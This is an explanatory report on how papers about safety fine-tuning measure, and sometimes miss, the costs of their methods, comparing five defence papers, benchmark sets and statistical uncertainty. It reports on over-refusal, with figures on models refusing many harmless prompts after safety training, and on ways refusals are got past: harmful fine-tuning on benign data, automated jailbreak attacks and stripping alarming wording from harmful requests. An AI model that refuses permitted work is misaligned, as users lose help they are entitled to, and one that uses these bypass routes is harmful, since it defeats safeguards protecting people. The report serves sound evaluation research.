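# How Safety Fine-Tuning Papers Measure, and Miss, the Costs of Their Methods

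## What safety fine-tuning is and how its costs are measured

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that makes an existing AI language model produce fewer harmful answers. The term also covers methods that keep a model safe while someone trains it for another purpose, and methods that make its safety hard to remove. Papers that propose such methods often report a large gain in safety with little or no loss of usefulness. How much readers can trust the claim about usefulness depends on what the researchers measured.

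### Models, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It runs on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The model gets its skills from training rather than from a programmer writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In fine-tuning, a later and far smaller stage, a developer continues the training on a chosen set of examples, such as medical texts or questions paired with good answers. The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning under study.

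Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. Many experiments therefore use low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses W + BA instead of W, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and r = 8, B and A together have 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports a trainable share as low as 0.01%.

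A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers teach models to refuse by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A model should refuse a request for help with fraud but answer a harmless question that only sounds like one. Training can make a model refuse too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both as drift from the model's original safety policy.

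### What the methods promise

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers without changing how it otherwise behaves.

Safety-preserving fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to let someone teach an already safe model a new task, such as sorting film reviews, without weakening its refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give two conditions such a method should meet. "Resistance" means that the model's harmfulness stays low after fine-tuning on the user's data. "Stability" means that the model does the user's task about as well as it would have without the protection.

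Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model stays safe when someone later alters its weights. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the hope is that removing the safeguards would take effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Current methods are far from achieving this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best tamper-resistant methods for removing unwanted capabilities withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

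Any of these methods, when researchers put it to the test, is a defence.

### The 2023 finding on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had already been trained to refuse harmful requests, for one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories prohibited by the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

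The rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, which is an increase from one of the 330 answers to about 53 for the Llama model. Dolly, a second everyday dataset, also raised the rate, to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

As a simple remedy, Qi and colleagues then mixed examples of refusal into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 such examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, all far above the original 5.5%.

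The effect has held up in later studies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. It rose much less when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. This suggests that the main cause is what is new in the training examples rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues ran their own tests on more recent models and also found that harmless examples can compromise safety.

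### The idea of a tax

The cost that safety work imposes on a model is called the *alignment tax*, a term older than most of these methods. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and later posted the talk online as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* made an early attempt to measure the tax on large language models. In it, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the worry that aligned models (models trained or steered to behave as people want) might be weaker than raw ones.

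Askell and colleagues tested a mild intervention. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant in front of each request, and in a second version used fine-tuning to build the effect of those conversations into the weights. On two programming tests, the sample conversations made the smaller models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both versions slightly reduced accuracy at every model size. The effect therefore depended on the model and the test. Askell and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax was small for large models, and added that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

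Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, defines the idea more precisely in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the aligned model performs worse on some capability than the unaligned model, there is a performance tax *on that capability*. The tax can be negative, since alignment sometimes raises scores. Standard benchmarks are poor at detecting some performance taxes, and Leike gives the example of a model that refuses legitimate uses.

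LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses "safety tax" as a synonym for "alignment tax" and includes developers' time and computing power as well as lost performance. This report uses "safety tax" only for the capability that a model loses through safety training, so wrongful refusals need a separate measure.

### Four rates

Most figures in this field are simple fractions. Researchers give the model a fixed list of requests, called the prompt set, and a judge labels each answer. The judge may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model.

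- **Harmful-answer rate** = answers the judge marks as harmful ÷ harmful prompts in the set. Papers also call it attack success rate, harmful score or harmfulness rate.
- **Compliance rate** = harmful prompts the model does not refuse ÷ harmful prompts in the set.
- **Over-refusal rate** = harmless prompts the model refuses ÷ harmless prompts in the set.
- **Capability**, measured as accuracy = test questions the model answers correctly ÷ questions in the test.

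The harmful-answer rate and the compliance rate have the same denominator and are easy to confuse. They differ when a model complies with a harmful request but produces nothing harmful. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a model asked for hateful text wrote something essentially harmless, and the judge still recorded the request as fulfilled. Their "harmfulness score" is the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfils, so it is closer to a compliance rate than its name suggests. The harmfulness rate in Qi and colleagues' experiment is much stricter, because an answer with a score of 4 does not count towards it. The same figure, such as 16%, would therefore describe quite different models on the two measures.

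The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, so researchers can't measure it with harmful prompts, no matter how many they collect or how good their judge is.

### An invented result

Suppose a paper proposes a new safety training method and reports two results. The harmful-answer rate falls from 20% to 2%, and accuracy on a task stays at 70%. The paper concludes that the method has no costs. In the table below, the first two rows show these results, and the other three show results the paper could have reported. All the figures are invented. The last column describes a model that refuses every request.

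| Measure (invented figures) | Starting model | After safety training | Model that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Printed:* harmful-answer rate | 20% (40 of 200) | 2% (4 of 200) | 0% |
| *Printed:* accuracy on the chosen task | 70% (350 of 500) | 70% (350 of 500) | 0% |
| *Not printed:* over-refusal rate | 4% (10 of 250) | 22% (55 of 250) | 100% |
| *Not printed:* accuracy on other tasks | 60% (300 of 500) | 51% (255 of 500) | 0% |
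| *Not printed:* harmful-answer rate over five seeds | one model, no training run | 2% to 11%, mean 6.4% | 0% |

Both rows the paper printed are accurate, and the method does make the model safer. But the model now refuses more than 20% of harmless requests, up from 4%. Its accuracy also fell nine points on tasks the paper did not test.

The last row shows the effect of the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. A different seed gives a slightly different model. Here the paper reported the best of five runs. An average run leaves a harmful-answer rate of 6.4%, which is still a clear improvement on 20% but three times the published figure. A spread of nine points is plausible. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, the same model after the same training had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending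 on the seed.

A harmful-answer rate is not enough on its own to evaluate a model, because a model that always refuses gets a perfect score on every harmful prompt set despite being useless. A program that prints the same apology to every user would score just as well.

Few published defences are that crude, but the table can illustrate a weaker version of the problem. If the starting model refused a random 90% of all requests, its harmful-answer rate would drop from 20% to 2%, exactly the published gain, although it had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate would rise from 4% to about 90%, and its accuracy on the task would fall from 70% to 7%.

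The steady 70% accuracy in the second printed row rules out random refusal, but the model could still be refusing anything that looks dangerous. Arithmetic questions, for example, contain little that resembles a harmful request, so a model could pass a whole arithmetic test while refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Some scoring methods can also miss refusals. Askell and colleagues ran a comparison test in which the model wrote nothing; they compared the probabilities it assigned to ready-made answers. A model may do well on such a test even if it would refuse the same question in conversation.

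### What "free" can mean

A claim that a defence is free can mean that no cost exists, that the tests detected none, or that nobody looked for one.

The claim that a method has no cost covers every use of the model that anyone cares about, so no single test can establish it. The large models in Askell and colleagues' study gained on programming and lost a little on word prediction, and a paper with only the programming results would have shown no tax. The claim could still be true, and Leike's negative taxes show that a gain is possible too.

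"We detected no cost" is a more modest claim, and its value depends on how small a cost the test could detect. In the invented example, the model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly both before and after. If the two tests are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change extends nearly six points in either direction. Using the same 500 questions both times usually narrows that range, but readers can't tell by how much unless the paper reports the results for each question. The unchanged score of 70% is therefore good evidence against a 20-point loss, but poor evidence against a loss as small as two points.

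Researchers leave some costs unmeasured, sometimes openly. Qi and colleagues, for example, called a thorough study of the trade-off between safety and usefulness crucial but placed it outside the scope of their work. In other cases, the usual measures miss a cost. Huang and colleagues' two conditions, resistance and stability, are measured by a harmful score and accuracy on the user's own task. A defence can do well on both and still refuse a quarter of the harmless questions outside that task, because neither measure includes such questions.

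A paper's evidence can differ from one cost to another. The invented paper tested for a loss of accuracy on one task and detected none. It has no results on harmless requests, yet the word "free" in its conclusion covers both costs.

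## What published papers report and leave out

Published defence papers differ widely in which costs they measure. The table below compares five, one from 2025 and four from 2026. They are a convenience sample, taken from the top of a longer list of recent candidates. They can show how researchers report costs, but estimating how common each practice is would take a systematic count over a defined body of work, such as every defence paper at one conference.

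### Five papers side by side

Two of the five papers propose safety training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that refuse plain harmful requests but comply when someone disguises them. Its method, DeepRefusal, switches off the internal signal most closely tied to refusal at random points during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mistral-7B, which has no safety guardrails, and trains it to give safe, informative answers instead of blanket refusals.

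The other three papers propose methods for safety-preserving fine-tuning. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's internal response to a few harmful questions close to what it was before fine-tuning. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds one safety example to every hundred task examples, choosing the safety examples that best correct the model's own unsafe answers. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) merges a separately trained refusal component into the fine-tuned model.

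Most names in the table refer to public tests. AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF, DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI supply harmful prompts. XSTest and OR-Bench supply harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. GSM8K contains school math problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a language model grades or compares open-ended answers. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

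| | Xie and colleagues | Hashemzadeh and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Ham and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 500 from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF and four other sets; no sizes in main text | 1,000 from BeaverTails | BeaverTails test set; no size given | DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI; no sizes given |
| Judge of harm | Not named | GPT-4o, with checks by other models and by people | BeaverTails classifier | BeaverTails classifier | Llama-Guard-3-8B |
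| Over-refusal | Own settings in main text; rivals in appendix | Main text and appendix | None found | None found | Main text, as charts for one task |
| Capability | MMLU, GSM8K, MT-Bench | TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval | The fine-tuning task (four tried) | The fine-tuning task (three tried) | The fine-tuning task (seven tried) |
| Tuning of rival defences | Not described | Not described in main text | Mostly official settings | Search for six of eight rivals | Equal amounts of safety data; no search described |
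| Repeat runs | Three seeds, for one attack only | Three seeds | Three runs, in one side experiment | Three seeds in the main comparison | None found |
| Code | Linked | Linked | Linked | No link found | No link found |

All five papers measure both harm and capability, but their capability tests cover different ranges of tasks. Lu et al., Ham et al. and Zhang et al. each tested the model only on the kind of task they had just fine-tuned it for, which can't detect losses on other tasks. Lu et al. nevertheless conclude that their method preserves "general capabilities on downstream tasks".

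Researchers also tuned the rival defences with unequal care. Ham and colleagues tried several settings for most of theirs. For one of them, Lisa, the harmful-answer rate ranged from 73.6% to 26.8% depending on a single setting, so a careless choice could have made it look almost useless. Lu and colleagues ran Lisa at its official settings, which may not have suited their experiment.

### Inherited metrics

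Lu and colleagues state that their evaluation follows the two earlier papers that introduced the defences Booster and Antidote. Ham and colleagues cite the same two papers for their metrics, along with the papers on Vaccine and Lisa. Tiansheng Huang is the first author of all four, and of the 2024 survey that set out resistance and stability. These papers measure resistance by the rate of harmful answers and stability by accuracy on the user's task.

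The two later teams also share many design details. Both use BeaverTails for the prompts and the judge, and both test on 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, 1,000 news items and 1,000 GSM8K problems. In their standard experiment, each team fine-tunes on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

Even when papers share an experimental design, their results can be hard to compare. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a model protected by Booster scored 76.2% in Lu and colleagues' experiment and 40.0% in Ham and colleagues'. Both used the same metric and test, and similar models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B). But one team trained for 20 passes through the data and the other for three, and Ham and colleagues attributed their low score partly to using different harmful data to prepare the defence and to attack it. Neither score can therefore be treated as Booster's accuracy in general.

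Later papers inherit the gaps in a design as well, and neither of these two contains an over-refusal rate.

Sometimes the gap is already there in the definition of the problem. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, propose another form of safety-preserving fine-tuning and write its goal as:

minimise L(W₀ + ΔW; D_task), subject to L(W₀ + ΔW; D_safe) ≤ L(W₀; D_safe) + ε

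Here W₀ is the starting model's weights and ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output departs from the answers in a dataset. D_task holds the user's examples, D_safe holds harmful prompts paired with refusals, and ε is the increase in safety loss that the developer will tolerate. A model could do the user's task perfectly, refuse every other request, and still meet this objective, because no term covers harmless requests outside the task. The objective therefore gives researchers no reason to test how the model handles those requests, although they can still do so.

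Over-refusal was possible in both of the papers that reused Huang's metrics. Ham and colleagues found that training their refusal component only on harmful prompts made it refuse all inputs. They fixed this by adding harmless prompts with ordinary answers, but they don't report how many harmless requests the final model still refuses. An appendix shows that the starting model answered harmfully 19.2% of the time and the final model 8.4%. The defence therefore made the model safer than it was at the start, and such a change often brings extra refusals. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.8% to 77.5% over the same process, but as with the invented result, that rules out only indiscriminate refusal.

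Lu and colleagues argue indirectly that their method leaves harmless requests alone. They measured how far the model's internal responses to various prompts lay from its response to one harmful question, the anchor. The average distance was about 2.5 for harmful prompts and about 6.8 for harmless ones, so a constraint at the anchor should mostly affect the harmful group. However, the harmless prompts were 100 film-review sentences from SST-2, which a model can easily tell from a request for a bomb recipe. Harmless questions with alarming words in them are harder to tell apart from harmful ones, and the comparison includes no prompts chosen to test this.

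### Main text, appendix and abstract

A paper can report over-refusal rates where many readers never see them. Xie and colleagues list over-refusal among their three kinds of metric, but they put the over-refusal comparison between DeepRefusal and rival methods in an appendix. They gave each model 200 harmless prompts, half from XSTest and half from OR-Bench. The rivals included circuit breakers, a form of safety training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, and plain refusal training on the same data as DeepRefusal.

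| Over-refusal rate | DeepRefusal | Circuit breakers | Plain refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 16.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.5% | 17.0% | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 27.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 30.5% | 16.5% | 20.0% |

On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal refused 58 of the 200 harmless prompts and circuit breakers refused 33. On Mistral-7B, DeepRefusal refused 17 and circuit breakers 54. These two gaps and the one on Gemma-7B are too large to put down to chance in the choice of prompts. The gap on Llama-2-7B is only nine prompts and could easily be chance. Averaged over the four models, the refusal rates are 22.4% for DeepRefusal and 19.3% for circuit breakers. If a paper had reported results for only Llama-3-8B or only Mistral-7B, the choice of model would have determined which method looked much worse.

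Xie and colleagues say circuit breakers have low refusal rates because the method partly replaces refusal with other ways of suppressing harmful content, sometimes by producing nonsense. But they instructed their judge to count nonsense as a refusal. If the judge did so, the lower rates mean that users got answers more often, which is an advantage for them.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that DeepRefusal achieves safety without significantly increasing over-refusal, but the appendix doesn't include the four starting models' rates, which are needed to check this. The test may also be easy for DeepRefusal, because they trained it on 500 other prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench to reduce over-refusal. It could refuse harmless requests more often if they differed in style from those prompts.

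A loss of capability can be just as easy to miss in the main text if the discussion skips the table that reports it. DeepRefusal lowered the MT-Bench score, which runs from 1 to 10, on all four models, including from 6.89 to 5.94 on Llama-3-8B and from 6.55 to 5.65 on Mistral-7B. Circuit breakers never lowered it by more than 0.25. Xie and colleagues discuss the much smaller changes on MMLU and GSM8K but leave out MT-Bench, and they claim "minimal performance degradation" in their abstract. Users would notice the MT-Bench drop whatever its cause. The training data is probably responsible, rather than DeepRefusal's special step, since plain refusal training on the same data lowered the score by an average of 0.76 points, compared with 0.75 for DeepRefusal.

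The same discussion contrasts DeepRefusal with circuit breakers, which reportedly lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 75.44% to 42.84%. The second number may be wrong, because the reported scores with circuit breakers are identical for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on both GSM8K (42.84%) and MMLU (58.82%). Those scores are plausible for Mistral-7B, which scored 41.70% and 59.00% before any safety training. Two different models are very unlikely to match to the hundredth of a percentage point on both tests, so the Llama-3-8B entries may be a copying error. If they are, the paper loses its main evidence that circuit breakers harm capability.

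Abstracts raise a similar problem, because the author has to choose one comparison out of many. According to the abstract of *DataRx*, the method cuts the average harmful-answer rate of Llama-3-8B from 59.23% to 13.70%. The higher figure comes from models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with randomly chosen safety examples from BeaverTails. Those examples raised the rate, which was 20.24% without any safety examples. DataRx therefore lowers the rate by 45.5 percentage points compared with random selection, but by only 6.5 compared with using no safety examples. Both comparisons are fair for different questions, and readers can make either one from the main results table.

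The 13.70% figure is itself uncertain, because a later table in the same paper gives 17.19% for what appears to be the same model, method and safety data. The two tables agree on the other two models. Without repeat runs, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from chance, a change in the set-up or an error. At 17.19%, the improvement over doing nothing would shrink to about three percentage points.

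### Costs that authors show

Some of the same papers are open about costs. The clearest display is a main-text table in which Xie and colleagues vary the strength of DeepRefusal, that is, the probability p of switching off the refusal signal. The table gives a harmful-answer rate and an over-refusal rate for each of six operating points. These are four of them, for Llama-3-8B:

| p | Harmful answers, plain prompts | Harmful answers, one automated attack | Over-refusal |
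|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The settings give nearly the same results on plain harmful prompts, but the strongest refuses half of all the harmless prompts and the weakest a fifth. The benefit of a stronger setting appears only under the attack, which searches for wording that gets past the model's refusals. Xie and colleagues chose p = 0.5 because, as the table shows, raising it to 0.7 left the attack's success rate at 2.0% but increased over-refusal to 40.5%. A reader who cares more about answering harmless requests than about resisting such attacks could reasonably choose a lower setting.

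Lu and colleagues also vary the strength of their defence, but they measure its effects with only the two inherited metrics. Their strongest setting reduced harmful answers from 5.8% to 4.1% and lowered accuracy on film reviews by 1.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues report that settings that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Their evidence is a set of charts for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. The main tables cover seven tasks, three models and all the rival methods, but they contain only harmful-answer rates and task accuracy, so readers can't compare how often DataRx and its rivals lead models to refuse harmless prompts on the other six tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as generally within about 2%, but the tables also show the largest drops, such as a fall from 54.36% to 51.18% on GSM8K for Mistral-7B.

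Hashemzadeh and colleagues point out that their main metric, a safety score, cannot detect over-refusal because it counts a polite refusal as safe. As a control, they built a version of their system from components trained only on a stock refusal, and it refused almost everything. Its safety scores on four categories of harmful prompt ranged from 98.1% to 100%, well above those of the system they were proposing. A separate informativeness score, from 1 to 10, was needed to tell the two apart, and even there the refusing model got about 5, which the scale defines as neutral.

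Hashemzadeh and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, using harmless OR-Bench prompts designed to provoke refusals. Their largest model refused 1.86%, compared with 1.33% for the starting model. Both rates are very low, but they caution that the starting model refuses little because it has no guardrails. They counted an answer as a refusal when its opening resembled a standard refusal phrase, so they could have missed answers that avoided the question in other words.

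The same paper covers capability less evenly. Hashemzadeh and colleagues report that accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 0.37 to 0.55 and that the model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4% to 8%. They also disclose "performance trade-offs" on MMLU and GSM8K, which they leave to future work to improve. The main text gives no figures for those two tests, so readers can't tell from it how large the losses were.

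## Harmful-prompt sets: content, size and leakage

A harmful-answer rate is measured on one particular list of requests. The five papers compared above used at least seven public lists, and three of the papers don't give the lists' sizes in their main text. A list's wording, topics and length can all make a defence look better or worse, as can any resemblance between the list and the data used to train the model.

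### Where the prompts come from

A language model wrote most of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), researchers wrote 50 requests by hand and had an uncensored model produce ten new ones for each. The resulting set is repetitive, and some of its prompts are muddled. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 requests for bomb-making instructions and one for an eco-terrorism attack that would damage the environment.

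HEx-PHI is the policy-based set of 330 requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment. A model can score badly on it by giving tailored financial advice as well as by helping with a crime.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) began as training data. Its prompts are the opening questions from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI assistant. Alpaca-7B, a small model, answered them, and more than 70 crowdworkers labelled the question-answer pairs under 14 categories of harm. The larger release has 333,963 labelled pairs but only 16,851 different prompts. The paper's own safety test used 140 prompts, ten per category. Later papers select their own prompts, so two "BeaverTails" rates may come from different prompts.

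Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* by having GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then writing 510 requests by hand, guided by the summary. Of these, 200 are direct requests modelled on earlier sets, including AdvBench. Another 100 come with a passage of background text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 include an image. A test of a text-only model can therefore use at most 400 requests, and some researchers use only the 200 direct ones.

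StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories. Souly and colleagues wrote about 70% of them and took the rest from earlier sources, including a tenth from AdvBench. They wanted requests that all the major developers prohibit and whose answers a person can check. They kept a prompt only if the latest models from those developers refused it. This filter suits a test of attacks, which try to overcome refusals. But a well-trained model should already score near zero on the prompts without an attack, so a defence has little room to show an improvement.

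Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench*, the newest of the six sets, to balance the topics. They sorted the prompts of ten earlier sets by topic and found nearly three times as many on fraud as on self-harm. Their own set has ten prompts on each of 44 topics, or 440 in all. It also includes 20 rewritten versions of each prompt, for example as a question, in slang or in another language, which add another 8,800.

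The sets share few prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled AdvBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench, the direct part of HarmBench and 500 prompts from OR-Bench, and removing duplicates reduced the total only from 1,973 to 1,946. The sets are more alike in style than this small overlap suggests, since HarmBench's direct requests imitate AdvBench's.

### Why blunt prompts are easy to refuse

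*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench by scoring the similarity of every pair of prompts. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-identical match, and at 0.99, over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K's school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85. Both sets rely heavily on alarming words and phrases such as "steal" and "without getting caught".

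All of AdvBench's prompts are also commands, as Xie, Qi and colleagues point out. If nearly all the harmful examples in safety training are similar commands containing a word like "hack", the model can learn to refuse prompts with that word without learning to recognise a harmful purpose. This is because training makes refusals more likely on the harmful examples, and the model can use any feature that separates them from ordinary requests. It will then refuse test prompts with the same vocabulary, even if it would answer the same requests in calmer language. When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming language from AdvBench but kept the harmful intent, the average harmful-answer rate of ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. Learning to refuse such words can also make a model refuse harmless questions that contain them.

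The topics of the prompts can matter even when the wording is equally direct. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with three seeds and tested it on two sets of direct commands, AdvBench and their own DirectHarm4, which has 400 prompts in four categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail.

| Harmful-answer rate | Starting model | After fine-tuning on GSM8K |
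|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 prompts) | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| DirectHarm4 (400 prompts) | 2.75% | 11.00% |

On AdvBench, the number of harmful answers rose from one to an average of 1.3, so a paper that used only this set would have reported no loss of safety. On DirectHarm4, the number rose from 11 to 44, or 11% of the prompts. That percentage probably overstates how often the model fails on harmful requests in general, because Lyu and colleagues picked the categories for their difficulty. But the fourfold increase is a real loss of safety from the fine-tuning.

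### How much a small set can show

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 75 of 150 prompts. The observed rate is 50%, but another 150 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard way to work out which true rates are compatible with a count. For s harmful answers to n prompts, the 95% interval has these limits:

- **Lower limit:** the true rate at which s or more harmful answers would occur only 2.5% of the time.
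- **Upper limit:** the true rate at which s or fewer harmful answers would occur only 2.5% of the time.

In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) use the example of 75 in 150 to show how uncertain typical results are. The interval for that result runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives the upper limit:

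p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 100, p is about 3.6%, so a model that gave no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still give one to about one in 28 requests of the same kind. The table shows how the limits narrow as the set grows.

| Prompts in the test | True rate if no answers are harmful | True rate if half the answers are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% to 8.8% | 33.8% to 66.2% |
| 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
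| 150 | 0% to 2.4% | 41.7% to 58.3% |
| 520 | 0% to 0.7% | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| 12,000 | 0% to 0.03% | 49.1% to 50.9% |

The calculation assumes that each prompt is independent evidence, but near-copies are not. If AdvBench's 520 prompts amounted to 300 distinct requests, a perfect score would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2% instead of 0.7%. The interval also applies only to prompts like those in the set, so it would not have helped anyone anticipate the DirectHarm4 result.

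Beyer and colleagues report that the commonly used sets hold just 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that many papers test on only part of a set. They cite subsamples of 159, 100, 50 and 40 prompts. Researchers cut a set down to save computing time, focus on harder prompts or drop poor ones, and they often don't document which prompts they kept. Other teams then can't repeat the test or check whether any of the prompts were also in the training data. For a fair comparison, those teams must also rerun every rival method on their own selection, so the field may spend more computing time than the subsample saved.

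Comparisons between two models are even less certain, because chance affects both rates. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that the company's o1 model refused more harmful requests than existing models and fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts they estimated from a published chart. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 prompts and Claude to 247. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, o1 answered 232 of 250 and Claude 222, a gap that chance would produce about 12% of the time. The public sets therefore supported only the claim about harmful requests, although OpenAI's larger internal tests supported both claims. At the same rates, the XSTest gap would have reached the usual 5% threshold with about 400 harmless prompts.

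Few papers give readers enough information to make such checks. Only 16% of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in general used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

Small sets have advantages, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. Some automated attacks take a lot of compute. One widely used attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings, so requiring thousands of prompts would exclude many university groups. Small sets can also detect large effects. If a defence reduced harmful answers from 20 in 40 to 2 in 40, the confidence intervals would be 33.8% to 66.2% and 0.6% to 16.9%. These don't overlap, so the improvement would be clear. A carefully chosen subset can also replace a much larger test. In one study, 100 questions were enough to closely approximate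 models' results on all of MMLU, which has more than 15,000.

This argument for small sets is stronger for measuring a defence's benefits than its side effects. A successful defence may lower the harmful-answer rate under attack by tens of percentage points, but the extra refusals it causes may amount to only a few points, which a set of 40 or 100 prompts can easily miss. Measuring side effects also takes much less compute, because a plain harmful or harmless prompt needs only one answer from the model.

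### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's training data includes the test prompts or very similar ones. The model then refuses the test prompts partly because of this overlap, so its harmful-answer rate understates how often it would answer new harmful requests.

Lyu and colleagues added safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, to the GSM8K training data. When the examples were similar in style to the safety benchmarks, the harmful-answer rate on those benchmarks fell to almost 0%. They also wrote 100 harmful requests in a different form. The starting model handled nearly all of these safely, but after fine-tuning its harmful-answer rate on them was high, even with the safety examples included. The benchmark result was therefore a poor guide to the model's safety on other requests.

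Keeping the exact test prompts out of the training data does not prevent leakage. If a researcher divided AdvBench at random into a training half and a test half, many test prompts would have a near-copy in the training half. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 requests for development and 410 for testing, and they forbid researchers to tune a method on the test requests or on any with the same meaning. Leakage is a particular risk with BeaverTails because it is popular for both training and testing. A defence trained on some of its prompts will be tested on very similar ones if researchers use the others as the test set.

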